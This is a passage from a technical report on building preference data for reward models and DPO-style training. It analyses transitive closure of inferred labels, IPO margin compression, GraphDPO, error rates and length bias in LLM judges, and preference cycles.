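Another option is to avoid pairs altogether and train on the ranking itself. The usual method is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses,

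P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))) × exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking A first is 67%, and the chance of then picking B over C is 73%, so the full ranking has a probability of 49% and a loss of 0.72.

Under this loss, C is already one of the alternatives when the judge picks A, so there is no separate pair A over C to add or leave out. The Bradley–Terry loss on all three pairs instead counts A over C as another observation, even though it follows from the judge ranking A above B and B above C.

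This double counting does limited damage. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two approaches mathematically, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Under these conditions, both approaches give estimates that approach the true reward as the data grows. Training on whole rankings is more efficient because, with enough data, its estimates vary less from one dataset to another.

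The difference in efficiency can be small. If all the responses are equally good and each has its own freely adjustable score, Zhu and colleagues' formulas imply that splitting rankings into pairs increases the variance of the estimates by about 6% for rankings of four and about 14% for rankings of nine. A team would need roughly that many more rankings to get equally precise scores.

Keeping only neighbouring pairs from a ranking can be worse than double counting. Suppose responses B and C are equally good, A is better than both, and a judge prefers A to either one with odds of 4 to 1. If many judges rank all three and a builder keeps every pair, A beats C at the correct odds of 4 to 1. If the builder keeps only neighbours, the odds fall to 2.8 to 1, because this discards the comparison between A and C whenever B ranks between them, and A wins most of those comparisons.

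So there is a good statistical reason to keep every pair from a whole ranking, but it doesn't apply to pairs inferred from separate comparisons. In separate comparisons, someone chooses each pair before the judge gives a verdict, so the direct pairs don't have this bias and inferred pairs aren't needed to correct it.

### Lists against pairs in practice

Neural networks don't satisfy Zhu and colleagues' assumptions, and in one experiment lists were much better than pairs. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model that works differently from those discussed so far. It reads a written principle, such as a preference for concise answers, along with a prompt and a list of responses. It then reasons in text and writes a score for each response and a ranking.

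The training data had about 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. The test used principles that were not in the training data and prompts from a different source. The next table shows how often each version ordered two responses correctly.

| Version | Chat | Code | Safety | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.7% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 66.6% | 71.3% |
| Trained on pairs | 74.4% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% | 73.2% |
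| Trained on lists | 81.6% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 79.6% | 81.9% |

Training on lists raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while training on pairs raised it by only 1.9 and barely helped with code. A list of ten responses contains up to 45 pairs, so the pairs should have held most of the information about their order. Training on many pairs therefore doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

But it is unclear how much of this applies to Bradley–Terry reward models. Yu and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for putting two responses in the wrong order when they differed greatly in quality than when they were similar. A model that writes a ranking also has to learn to be consistent across the list, whereas a model that gives each response a single score is consistent automatically. Some of the benefit of training on lists may come from learning this consistency.

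### DPO and IPO

Many developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts with two copies of a language model, trains one of them and keeps the other fixed as a reference. The score of a response depends on how much more likely the trained copy is to produce it:

score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

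Here β is a constant that the developer chooses. DPO then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to these scores. Since each response still has a single score, inferred pairs affect DPO much as they affect a reward model, by strengthening the changes in score that the direct pairs already produce.

One weakness of DPO is that its loss can always fall further if the margins grow. If A never loses a comparison, for example, nothing in the loss stops its margin over the others from growing without limit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) deals with this by giving every margin a fixed target. Leaving out β, the loss for a pair is

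loss = (margin − 1/τ)²

where τ is another constant that the developer chooses. A larger τ means a smaller target and keeps the trained model closer to the reference. The loss rises if the margin is too small, but also if it is too large.

This makes IPO a poor match for transitive closure. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a result for a chain of n responses, each preferred to the next, assuming that the reference model assigns all the responses equal probability.

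With three responses and only the two direct pairs, IPO can meet both targets exactly. A is 1/τ above B, B is 1/τ above C, and A is therefore 2/τ above C. Adding the inferred pair creates a conflict, because IPO wants the margin between A and C to be 1/τ as well. If g is the margin between neighbours, the total loss is

2(g − 1/τ)² + (2g − 1/τ)²

This is smallest when g = 2/(3τ). An extra label in favour of A therefore reduces the margin between A and C from 2/τ to 4/(3τ).

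The effect grows with chain length. The gap between the best and worst responses is (n − 1)/τ with direct pairs alone and 2(n − 1)/(nτ) with the closure. The next table gives the gaps in units of 1/τ.

| Responses in the chain | Best to worst, direct pairs | Best to worst, closure | Between neighbours, closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

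However long the chain, the gap with the closure never reaches 2/τ.

Closure shrinks all the margins in a chain of length n by a factor of n/2 and leaves the order unchanged. If every prompt had a chain of the same length, dividing τ by n/2 would restore the margins, but no single value works for a dataset with chains of different lengths. A chain of three needs τ divided by 1.5, a chain of eight needs it divided by 4, and a prompt with only one pair needs no change.

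Closure can also improve what IPO learns from a knockout. With direct pairs alone, IPO puts every response that lost to the champion 1/τ below it. In the eight-response bracket, these are B, which lost in the first round, C, which lost in the semi-final, and E, which lost in the final. If IPO can set each score freely, adding the inferred pairs moves E to 0.4/τ below the champion and C to 0.67/τ below, while B stays at 1/τ. This order is sensible because E had won two matches, C one and B none. The champion's margins over most of the other responses shrink, but the ranking is more detailed.

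### Losses that handle closure better

Fisch and colleagues compared IPO with their own "pessimistic" variant of DPO, which penalises the trained model for giving too little probability to responses the reference model would produce. This penalty keeps the margins finite and, as in IPO, gives each pair a target margin.

They tested IPO and pessimistic DPO on a toy problem with three responses, whose probabilities the methods could adjust directly. The direct labels ranked the responses, and the inferred label compared the best with the worst. Adding the inferred pair clearly compressed the probabilities under IPO. Under pessimistic DPO, the change was too small to see across four values of β and six penalty strengths.

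The shape of the loss helps explain the difference. As the earlier example showed, the Bradley–Terry loss has a very small gradient when the margin between A and C is already wide. Pessimistic DPO builds on that loss, so it penalises moving away from its target less than IPO does. IPO's loss grows with the square of the distance from the target, so its gradient is largest for those wide margins.

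A squared loss can still work well with inferred pairs if its targets are consistent. Fisch and colleagues' main proposal, reward model distillation, first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains the language model with a squared loss to reproduce the differences between the reward model's scores. If the reward model scores A 0.5 above B and B 1.2 above C, the target for A over C is 1.7. The language model can match all three targets at once, so including the inferred pair doesn't change the ideal solution.

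The toy problem is only weak evidence about real training because it has no neural network and no new prompts. Fisch and colleagues didn't test transitive closure in their experiments with language models, where pessimistic DPO did no better than the distillation methods. In the toy problem, adding the inferred pair left pessimistic DPO almost unchanged, which is reassuring but also means that the pair brought no visible benefit.

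### Training on a preference graph

*Beyond Pairs*, which introduced a method called GraphDPO, takes an approach between separate pairs and full rankings. For each response, GraphDPO gathers all the worse responses to the same prompt and treats the comparison as one choice. If A is better than B and C, its loss is

loss for A = −log( exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C))) )

where s is the same kind of score as in DPO. B has a loss of its own against C. With only two responses, the method is the same as DPO.

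Sharing one choice limits how strongly the extra comparisons push up the score of a response that beats many others. When all the scores are still equal, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes up the score of the eight-response knockout's champion by 0.5 for each pair, which gives 1.5 for its three direct pairs and 3.5 for all seven of its pairs in the closure. With GraphDPO's shared choice, the push from all seven is 0.875 and cannot exceed 1. These figures leave out any averaging either method might apply afterwards.

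A poor response can still be pushed down repeatedly, because it appears in the loss term of every response that beats it. *Beyond Pairs* presents this as an advantage, since training corrects clearly bad responses first and makes finer distinctions later. It could also be a risk if the judge makes mistakes, because one wrong verdict might place a good response below several others, and the loss term for each of those would then push it down.

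The experiments used four-billion-parameter language models and eight attempts at each problem. The table compares GraphDPO with DPO and PRO, which trains on a strict ranking in the style of Plackett–Luce. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain maths problems, and APPS contains programming tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst attempts only | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
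| PRO, strict ranking | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

GraphDPO was clearly better on all three, and the differences were several times larger than the variation between its repeat runs. But transitivity can't explain the gains on the maths problems, where each attempt was either right or wrong. The graph therefore had only two levels, and no response ranked between two others. The DPO baseline also used only one pair from each set of eight attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how DPO would have done with all the available pairs.

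Ties are a more likely explanation for the gap between GraphDPO and PRO. If two attempts are both right, GraphDPO leaves them unordered, while PRO has to put one above the other and trains on that arbitrary order. In one programming example, two of the eight attempts passed every test, three passed 60% and three passed none. That gives 21 real preferences and 7 ties, so a strict ranking would order a quarter of the pairs arbitrarily.

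The results with fewer attempts support the same conclusion. With two attempts per maths problem, GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO scored 86.7%. Two responses can't form a chain, and the two losses should be the same when one attempt is right and the other wrong, so the 2.1-point difference probably comes from ties. It is more than half of the 3.7-point difference with eight attempts in the same set of runs.

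The programming tasks are better for evaluating chains, because attempts could pass different fractions of the tests and so fall into more than two levels. *Beyond Pairs* reports that GraphDPO's improvement over the untrained model was 16.8 points when the attempts had two levels, 25.9 with three and 36.2 with four or more. The paper attributes the larger improvements to the deeper graphs.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The last group contained only 13 of the 400 tasks. The comparison was also with the untrained model, so any other training method might show the same pattern. The groups may also be mislabelled. Only 188 tasks (47%) reportedly had at least two levels, but the two-level group alone contains 329, so it seems to include more than 200 tasks on which all eight attempts scored the same. The model would have failed some of these completely and solved others every time, which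 could explain the smaller average improvement even if transitivity had no effect.

### What to keep the same when adding pairs

The most useful precaution is to set the batch size in prompts, as Ouyang and colleagues did. The number of updates then depends on the number of prompts, so adding inferred pairs doesn't change it. If the T-pro team used such batches, its two 8B models had the same number of updates, and extra training can't explain the gain. If it instead shuffled individual pairs, the model with inferred pairs probably had more updates and more repetition.

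Batching by prompt also means that inferred pairs add very little computation. Once the model has scored all eight responses in a knockout, each further pair takes only one subtraction and one logistic function. If the responses don't all fit in memory, the developer can add up the gradients from several smaller batches before updating the model.

The total weight of each prompt should stay the same too. Without averaging, closure raises the weight of a complete eight-response knockout from 7 pairs to 12, while a prompt with a single comparison stays at 1. It also gives relatively more weight to prompts on which the judge was consistent. If a filter removes the final, the knockout has 6 direct pairs and closure raises that to only 8, so a complete knockout goes from having 17% more weight than the filtered one to having 50% more. Prompts whose responses differ clearly in quality probably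 survive such filters best, so the extra weight may go to the easiest examples.

As a side effect, averaging reduces the weight of each direct pair in the complete knockout from 1/7 to 1/12 and gives 42% of the prompt's weight to inferred labels. A developer can avoid such a large shift by keeping the prompt's total weight fixed and trying several shares for the inferred pairs, starting from zero. If 10% works better than 42%, comparing only no closure with full closure could miss the benefit.

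The best number of training passes may differ with and without inferred pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model was at its best after one pass, while LiRE's kept improving over thousands of passes. It therefore makes sense to compare models trained with and without inferred pairs after the same number of updates, and again with each at the point where it performs best on held-out data.

The held-out data has to use different prompts from the training data. If a developer splits the transitive closure at random, A over B and B over C may end up in the training set and A over C in the held-out set. A reward model that has learned the first two will always get the third right, so accuracy on held-out pairs would rise even if the model had become no better at judging responses to new prompts.

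## When is an inferred label as reliable as a direct one?

An inferred label is as reliable as a fresh comparison of the same two responses if the judge mostly errs when responses are close in quality. If the judge errs equally often on easy and hard pairs, a label inferred from a single chain of comparisons is less reliable, although the extra results in a knockout tournament can make up for this. If the judge has a consistent bias, such as a preference for long responses, the inferred labels repeat it. Real judges seem to make all three kinds of error.

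### Mistakes on close calls

Let a, b and c be the true scores of responses A, B and C. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the errors in different comparisons are independent. Comparing A with B and B with C gives an inferred label in only two cases. Either A beats B and B beats C, or C beats B and B beats A. The odds of the first chain against the second are

[P(A over B) × P(B over C)] / [P(B over A) × P(C over B)] = exp(a − b) × exp(b − c) = exp(a − c)

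A new, direct comparison of A with C has the same odds, so the inferred label is exactly as accurate. This result is derived from the assumptions rather than measured. Because b cancels out, it holds even if B is the best or worst of the three. It also holds for longer chains.

Suppose the judge has a 70% chance of correctly preferring A to B, and the same chance of correctly preferring B to C. Both verdicts are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. An inferred label is therefore right in 49 cases out of 58, or 84.5%. Multiplying 70% by 70% understates this accuracy because it includes the 42% of cases that produce no chain, and so no inferred label.

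### Soft labels

A builder can store the probability itself as a soft label, in place of a hard label that treats A over C as certain. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, a neural network for ranking search results, and gave the formula for combining two probabilities. If P is the chance of A over B and Q the chance of B over C, then

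P(A over C) = PQ / (1 − P − Q + 2PQ)

The odds of the two steps multiply, so if both steps are above 50% but below 100%, the inferred preference is stronger than either. Two steps of 70% give 84.5%, as before. Two steps of 50% give 50%, and two certain steps give certainty.

RankNet's loss accepts these probabilities directly. For a margin m and a soft label P, it is

loss = log(1 + exp(m)) − P × m

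The loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of P. This margin is 0.85 for a 70% label and 1.69 for an 84.5% label, which is the sum of two 70% margins. A soft inferred label therefore fits the soft direct labels exactly and doesn't change the ideal solution. With a hard label, widening the margin always lowers the loss.

Burges and colleagues used hard labels in their experiments, except in one where they gave ties a label of 50%, which made little difference. They didn't test soft labels from chains. Many ranking methods still treat inferred preferences as certain. *BlitzRank* (2026), for example, describes a preference inferred from a chain as "already certified".

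The probabilities for the direct pairs are hard to obtain. Burges and colleagues suggest collecting several people's preferences for each pair, which costs more. A language model's confidence is cheaper but may be uninformative. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found almost no difference in confidence between judges' correct and incorrect verdicts. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' probabilities are often inconsistent with any single set of scores. When they are, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the probabilities can produce a worse ranking than using the verdicts alone.

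### Mistakes at a fixed rate

Now suppose the judge has the same probability e of getting any comparison wrong, however far apart the responses are, as in LiRE's label-flip test. Suppose also that all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely, and that the judge prefers A to B and B to C.

| True order, best first | Chance of these two verdicts | Is A over C right? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1 − e)² | Yes |
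| A, C, B | e(1 − e) | Yes |
| B, A, C | e(1 − e) | Yes |
| B, C, A | e(1 − e) | No |
| C, A, B | e(1 − e) | No |
| C, B, A | e² | No |

The "yes" rows add up to 1 − e², and all six rows add up to 1 + 2e(1 − e). The accuracy of the inferred label is therefore

(1 − e²) / (1 + 2e(1 − e))

These figures are also derived. When direct labels have a 10% error rate, an inferred label is 83.9% accurate, compared with 90% for a fresh direct label. At a 30% error rate, the inferred label is 64.1% accurate, compared with 70%.

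The loss comes from chains in which B doesn't lie between A and C in quality. One of the two verdicts must then be wrong. If the judge is equally likely to get either one wrong, the inferred label is right only half the time. A Bradley–Terry judge is more likely to get the closer pair wrong, so the inferred label is right more than half the time.

Soft labels can be badly overconfident here. Entering 90% for both steps in RankNet's formula gives 98.8%, but the correct figure is 83.9%. The formula requires the probability for each particular pair, not a judge's average accuracy.

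The two direct labels in such a chain are also right only 83.9% of the time. B's win over C is evidence that B is good, which makes A's win over B a little more doubtful. Direct labels reach 90% overall because they are more accurate when B wins or loses both comparisons. So a builder who discounts the inferred label in a chain has the same reason to discount the direct ones.

### Chains inside a knockout

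Both derivations assume that the comparisons were chosen in advance. In a knockout tournament, however, early verdicts determine which responses are compared later, so a chain comes with other evidence about its responses.

Suppose four responses enter a knockout in which A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C in the final. A's win over B also supports the inferred label A over D. With a fixed error rate e and a random draw, summing the probabilities over all 24 possible orders gives the inferred label an accuracy of exactly 1 − e, the same as a direct label. With eight responses, the inferred labels are slightly more accurate on average than the direct ones.

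| Error rate | Direct label | Inferred, isolated chain | Inferred, eight-response knockout (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 83.9% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 72.7% | 82.4% |
| 30% | 70% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

With a Bradley–Terry judge, a label inferred from a four-response knockout can also be at least as reliable as a direct one. If a direct comparison of A with D would be right 70% of the time, the inferred label is right between 70% and 84.5% of the time, depending on how good the other two responses are.

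That range assumes a random draw, and inferred labels can be much less reliable under a particular draw. Suppose A is better than D, but A's first opponent is very strong and D's is very weak. A can be inferred to be better only if A beats its strong opponent and D loses to its weak one, which would both be upsets. D can be inferred to be better after only one upset, if it beats A's strong opponent in the final. Such a bracket seldom yields an inferred label for A and D, and most of the labels it does yield for them are wrong.

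The T-pro team grouped its brackets by model category, so its draw wasn't fully random. This may not matter much, because in the four-response calculation the inferred label is exactly as accurate as a direct one if the two responses in each first-round match are equally good.

Independence can also fail because an annotator's errors come from misjudging individual responses. In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who overrates B does so in every comparison. One annotator's judgements are then always consistent, so the inferred label always matches the one they would have given directly. If annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time, a chain from one annotator is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a fresh label from a random annotator. The chain does better because an annotator who places B between A and C usually sees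 a wide gap between A and C.

A language model that judges the whole tournament is probably similar, with some added randomness. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reverses 8% of its verdicts when asked again at a standard randomness setting.

### Shared biases

In the Bradley–Terry model, a judge's bias towards long or elaborate responses acts as a bonus added to their true scores. The judge compares the totals, so its verdicts can be transitive even when they are wrong.

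Suppose a judge favours longer responses, and response A is longer than B, which is longer than C. From A to B, and again from B to C, the true score rises by 0.3 but the length bonus falls by 0.8. The judge therefore rates A 0.5 above B and B 0.5 above C, and gets each of these comparisons wrong 62% of the time. The apparent gap between A and C is 1.0, so the inferred label is wrong 73% of the time, as often as a direct comparison of A and C by the same judge would be.

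If the judge in a knockout looked only at length, closure would add pairs with especially large differences in length, and the longer response would always be preferred. Closure adds pairs with wide gaps in quality in the same way when the judge is consistent. The length problem is a risk with a judge like the T-pro team's Qwen model, which favoured long responses.

Xu and colleagues prove that moving any amount from the quality scores to the bias leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so collecting more comparisons can't show how much of each verdict is due to bias. In 48 sets of verdicts, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold provided no information about the split between quality and bias. Inferred labels can't help either, since they come from the same verdicts.

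One solution is to write a short and an elaborate version of each response and have the judge compare them. The content is the same, so any consistent preference must come from the presentation. Xu and colleagues first tried this on 24 sets of verdicts and could measure the bias in all of them.

The bias varies greatly between judges. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen language models on sets of 30 answers of known quality, using elaborations that added no content. With five cheaper judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, counting wins identified only 50% to 80% of the five best answers. With most of the stronger judges, it identified all five. However, longer answers aren't always worse. On a set of news summaries where people scored longer summaries higher, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries identified from 52% to 43%.

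### The effect of one wrong verdict

Mistakes in a knockout come in clusters, even if inferred labels are as accurate as direct ones on average. In the eight-response bracket from earlier, the inferred labels A over F, A over G and A over H all depend on A's win over E in the final.

Suppose the verdict A over E is wrong, but every earlier verdict was right. A still beat the rest of its half and may be better than F, G and H. With a random draw, the chance that the inferred label is wrong is 1 in 3 for A over G, 1 in 5 for A over F, and 1 in 15 for A over H. On average, 0.6 of these three labels are wrong, and there is a 57% chance that all three are right. Wrong labels make up 14% of the dataset without closure (1 of 7) and 13% with it (1.6 of 12).

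An early mistake can be worse. Suppose H is the best of the eight responses but loses to G in the first round. G then loses to E, and E loses to A. Closure adds labels ranking H below E and A, so one bad verdict makes three of the twelve labels wrong, or 25%. Without closure, only one of the seven labels would be wrong.

### Do real judges err mostly on close calls?

Psychology research supports the assumption that mistakes are more common on close calls. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites this research when it assumes that annotators are more likely to label a pair correctly when the true difference in quality is larger.

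Data from human annotators is mostly consistent with this. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held out one annotator for each HelpSteer3 response pair and examined the pairs on which the others all chose the same winner. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their preference was slight and 100% when it was stronger. These rates overstate overall agreement, because the analysis left out pairs on which the other annotators disagreed.

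People are less consistent when the judgement is personal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own questions, then repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response again in 58.6% of cases where they had first rated it slightly better, and in 73.9% where they had rated it much better. With only 75 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. But even strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time, so a strong stated preference doesn't guarantee a reliable label.

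When language models act as judges, the link between transitivity and the quality gap seems to depend on the model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences generally became less transitive as the compared models got closer in quality, as you would expect from mistakes on close calls. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were less transitive overall, and their transitivity was about the same at every quality gap, which looks more like a fixed error rate. Inferred labels from a weak judge therefore call for more caution.

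Dataset builders can remove some close calls before chaining comparisons by letting judges declare ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found that judges declared more ties as pairs of search results became harder to separate, while their strict preferences were right at least 85% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders and dropping inconsistent verdicts, as the T-pro team did, probably has a similar effect, but it can discard many pairs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), changing the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge, when ties weren't allowed.

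Neither simple error model fits language models completely. If a judge ranks A above B and B above C, with independent noise, it should prefer A to C at least as reliably as it prefers A to B or B to C. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They found violations larger than noise could explain in nearly every case, even with the prompt and presentation order held fixed. Their alternative model assumes several rankings and some random guessing. Under that model, a chain could combine verdicts from two different rankings and infer a label that neither supports. It's unclear how common this is when judges compare responses to a prompt.

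### Checking inferred labels against fresh verdicts

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, comes closest to measuring the reliability of inferred labels directly. It takes chains in which a judge preferred A to B and B to C, then checks whether the judge also preferred A to C. The reported violation rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. If these are percentages of the testable chains, as the description suggests, they show how often each judge would contradict an inferred label.

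Other papers report the share of all triples that form a cycle, which makes inferred labels look better than they are. Qian and colleagues define their cycle rate this way. A consistent triple gives a chain for only one of the three ways to choose two of its comparisons. A cycle gives a chain for all three, and each chain implies a label that the third verdict contradicts. If a share k of triples are cycles, the share of inferred labels that the judge would contradict is

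3k / (1 + 2k)

A cycle rate of 5% therefore means that the judge would contradict about 14% of inferred labels.

When a fresh verdict contradicts an inferred label, either could be wrong. With a fixed error rate of 10%, for example, fresh verdicts would contradict 23% of the labels inferred from isolated chains, although only 16% of the inferred labels would be wrong. A judge with a strong length bias, however, might never contradict an inferred label, even if many were wrong.

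No one seems to have published the accuracy of labels inferred from a knockout tournament, but a dataset builder could estimate it from a small sample. Judging 400 inferred pairs directly would show how often direct labels contradict inferred ones, to within about three percentage points if the rate is near 10%. People or a different model should judge the same sample too, because the original judge's labels wouldn't reveal its own biases.

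## What happens when the comparisons contradict each other?

When comparisons contradict each other, transitive closure infers both "A over C" and "C over A". Knockout tournaments avoid this only because they never include the comparison that would reveal the contradiction. Two methods that remove contradictions before training have made language-model judges more consistent but hardly changed their agreement with people. Other researchers prefer to keep the contradictions because these may reflect what people really want, but the models they have built to do so have gained little on RewardBench 2 so far.

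### What closure does to a cycle

The smallest preference cycle is A over B, B over C, and C over A. Chaining the first two labels gives A over C, which contradicts the third. Chaining the other two pairs of labels gives B over A and C over B, so the transitive closure has six labels, with each pair of responses ranked in both directions.

The Bradley–Terry loss on two opposite labels is lowest when both responses have the same score, so training on this closure pushes the three scores together. Training on the three direct labels alone does the same, because equal scores also minimise their total loss. Closure therefore does little extra harm to an isolated cycle of three.

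Contradictions do harm when one mistake links in a cycle responses that the judge otherwise ordered correctly. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and a judge compares all six pairs and makes one mistake, preferring D to A. Chains then lead from every response to every other, so the closure has twelve labels, six of them wrong. If a reward model can set each score freely, the six direct labels put A and B level with each other and 1.1 above C and D. The closure makes all four scores equal, which loses the information in the judge's five correct comparisons.

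In graph theory, a strongly connected component is a group in which a chain of preferences leads from each response to every other. Transitive closure infers contradictory preferences for every pair within a component, but never for a pair that spans two components. Someone building a dataset can therefore find the components first, infer preferences only between them, and keep only the direct labels within them.

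### Why tournaments don't reveal cycles

A knockout tournament can't record a cycle. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, but the one that stays in the tournament longest can't have lost to any of the others. The SeqRank layouts and LiRE's sorted lists can't record a cycle either, as long as there are no ties, because they skip the comparisons whose results transitivity would predict, which are the ones that could reveal a cycle.

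The judge's preferences may still be cyclic. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. In a four-response knockout, whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round becomes champion. If A meets D, B beats C in the other match and A beats B in the final. The script then infers A over C, although the judge prefers C to A. In the other two draws, the only inferred label also contradicts the judge's preference.

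Running several brackets on the same responses can introduce the cycle into the data. In this example, any two of the three draws contain all three labels of the cycle between them. Anyone who combines brackets should check for components before computing the closure.

### Mistakes and disagreements

Some cycles are just mistakes, like the single wrong verdict above. Others arise although every label is correct, because no single ranking fits the preferences behind them. Suppose three people rank three responses:

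- The first ranks them A, B, C.
- The second ranks them B, C, A.
- The third ranks them C, A, B.

Three people can each rank A, B and C consistently, yet two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Even if nobody made a mistake, a builder who collected only the first two majority labels would infer that A is preferred to C, which most of the group rejects.

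In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This holds even if better responses rank higher on average, as long as each labeller's ranking is partly random.

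That result is weaker evidence against transitivity than it sounds, because a single cycle anywhere satisfies it. If three people rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. Eight responses contain 56 triples, so on average about three would be cyclic. At least one cycle is then likely, but most chains still hold. Real labellers agree more than random ones, which should make cycles rarer.

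Conflicting criteria can produce cycles, just as conflicting people can. One response may beat a second on honesty, the second may beat a third on helpfulness, and the third may beat the first on truthfulness. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, taking three measures at a time and favouring the model that did better on most of them. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Because the search covered many combinations of models and measures, this shows that such cycles exist but not how common they are.

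### How common are cycles?

The rate varies widely between language-model judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured it on four sets of three models answering the same instructions. The last column of the table comes from the formula in the previous section, assuming nearly all non-transitive cases are full cycles.

| Judge | Triples that form a cycle | Inferred labels the judge would contradict |
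|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | 11% to 22% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | 44% to 47% |
| Coin flips, for comparison | 25% | 50% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. Presentation order affected at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging each pair in both orders and averaging reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random. But some cycles remained even where order made no difference, so a filter like the T-pro team's would not remove every cycle. Letting the judge declare ties made non-transitivity more common.

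Cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. Among 20 models, there was no case where A beat B overall, B beat C, and C beat A. That is reassuring for ranking models on leaderboards, but a reward model's training pairs come from individual prompts, where the verdicts aren't averaged this way.

*Aligning with Logic* uses a stricter measure, the share of random five-item sets that contain no cycle. Coin flips would score 12%. When ten language models compared summaries for coherence, they scored between 82.5% and 96.2%. When they wrote out their reasoning first, the scores fell to between 42.6% and 82.3%. The paper suggests that reasoning may lead the models to apply different standards in different comparisons.

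A judge can score high on this measure and still be inaccurate. A judge that always picked the first response shown could score 100% if the responses in each set kept a fixed order. Mistral-7B scored 95.1% but agreed with people on only 63.6% of pairs, while GPT-3.5 scored 82.5% and agreed on 66.3%.

Human data looks more consistent, though there is less evidence. In the crowdsourced search judgements described earlier, 96% of strict triples were transitive. In a set of human comparisons of summaries, *Aligning with Logic* found no cycle in 98.4% of five-item sets. But that dataset has only about six comparisons per source text, and five summaries form ten pairs. Many cycles may have gone undetected because nobody compared the relevant pair.

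The rate can vary greatly with the choice of measure. In the example with one wrong verdict among four responses, 17% of the labels are wrong, 50% of the triples are cyclic, and 100% of the responses belong to a cyclic component. *ELSPR* (2025) reports a rate as high as 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, a capable language model, because it measures the share of responses in cyclic components, which isn't comparable with the rates for triples.

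### Filtering out contradictory pairs

*ELSPR* proposes a way to clean the training data for an evaluator, a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one:

1. Draw the comparisons as a tournament graph, with an arrow between every two responses from the winner to the loser.
2. Find the strongly connected components, which contain all the cycles.
3. Rebuild an order without cycles.
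4. Drop the pairs that don't fit this order, about 20% of the data, and train on the rest.

The evaluator trained on the filtered data was more consistent, with non-transitivity falling from 64.3% to 50.5%. Its agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, and its rank correlation with human evaluations from 0.96 to 0.97. The 0.6-point rise in agreement is hard to distinguish from chance with fewer than ten thousand test comparisons.

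A reward model wouldn't benefit from the gain in consistency because it is already consistent. The more useful finding is that removing a fifth of the evaluator's data caused no measurable loss. A builder could go further and replace the dropped labels with ones inferred from the rebuilt order. Where a dropped label contradicted that order, the replacement would reverse the judge's verdict, and *ELSPR*'s results don't show that the reversed label would be right.

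### Estimating a ranking and listing its pairs

*Aligning with Logic* takes that further step, with a method called REPAIR that replaces the noisy comparisons with a larger, consistent set:

1. For each response, subtract losses from wins and divide by the number of comparisons. This is its win-loss rate.
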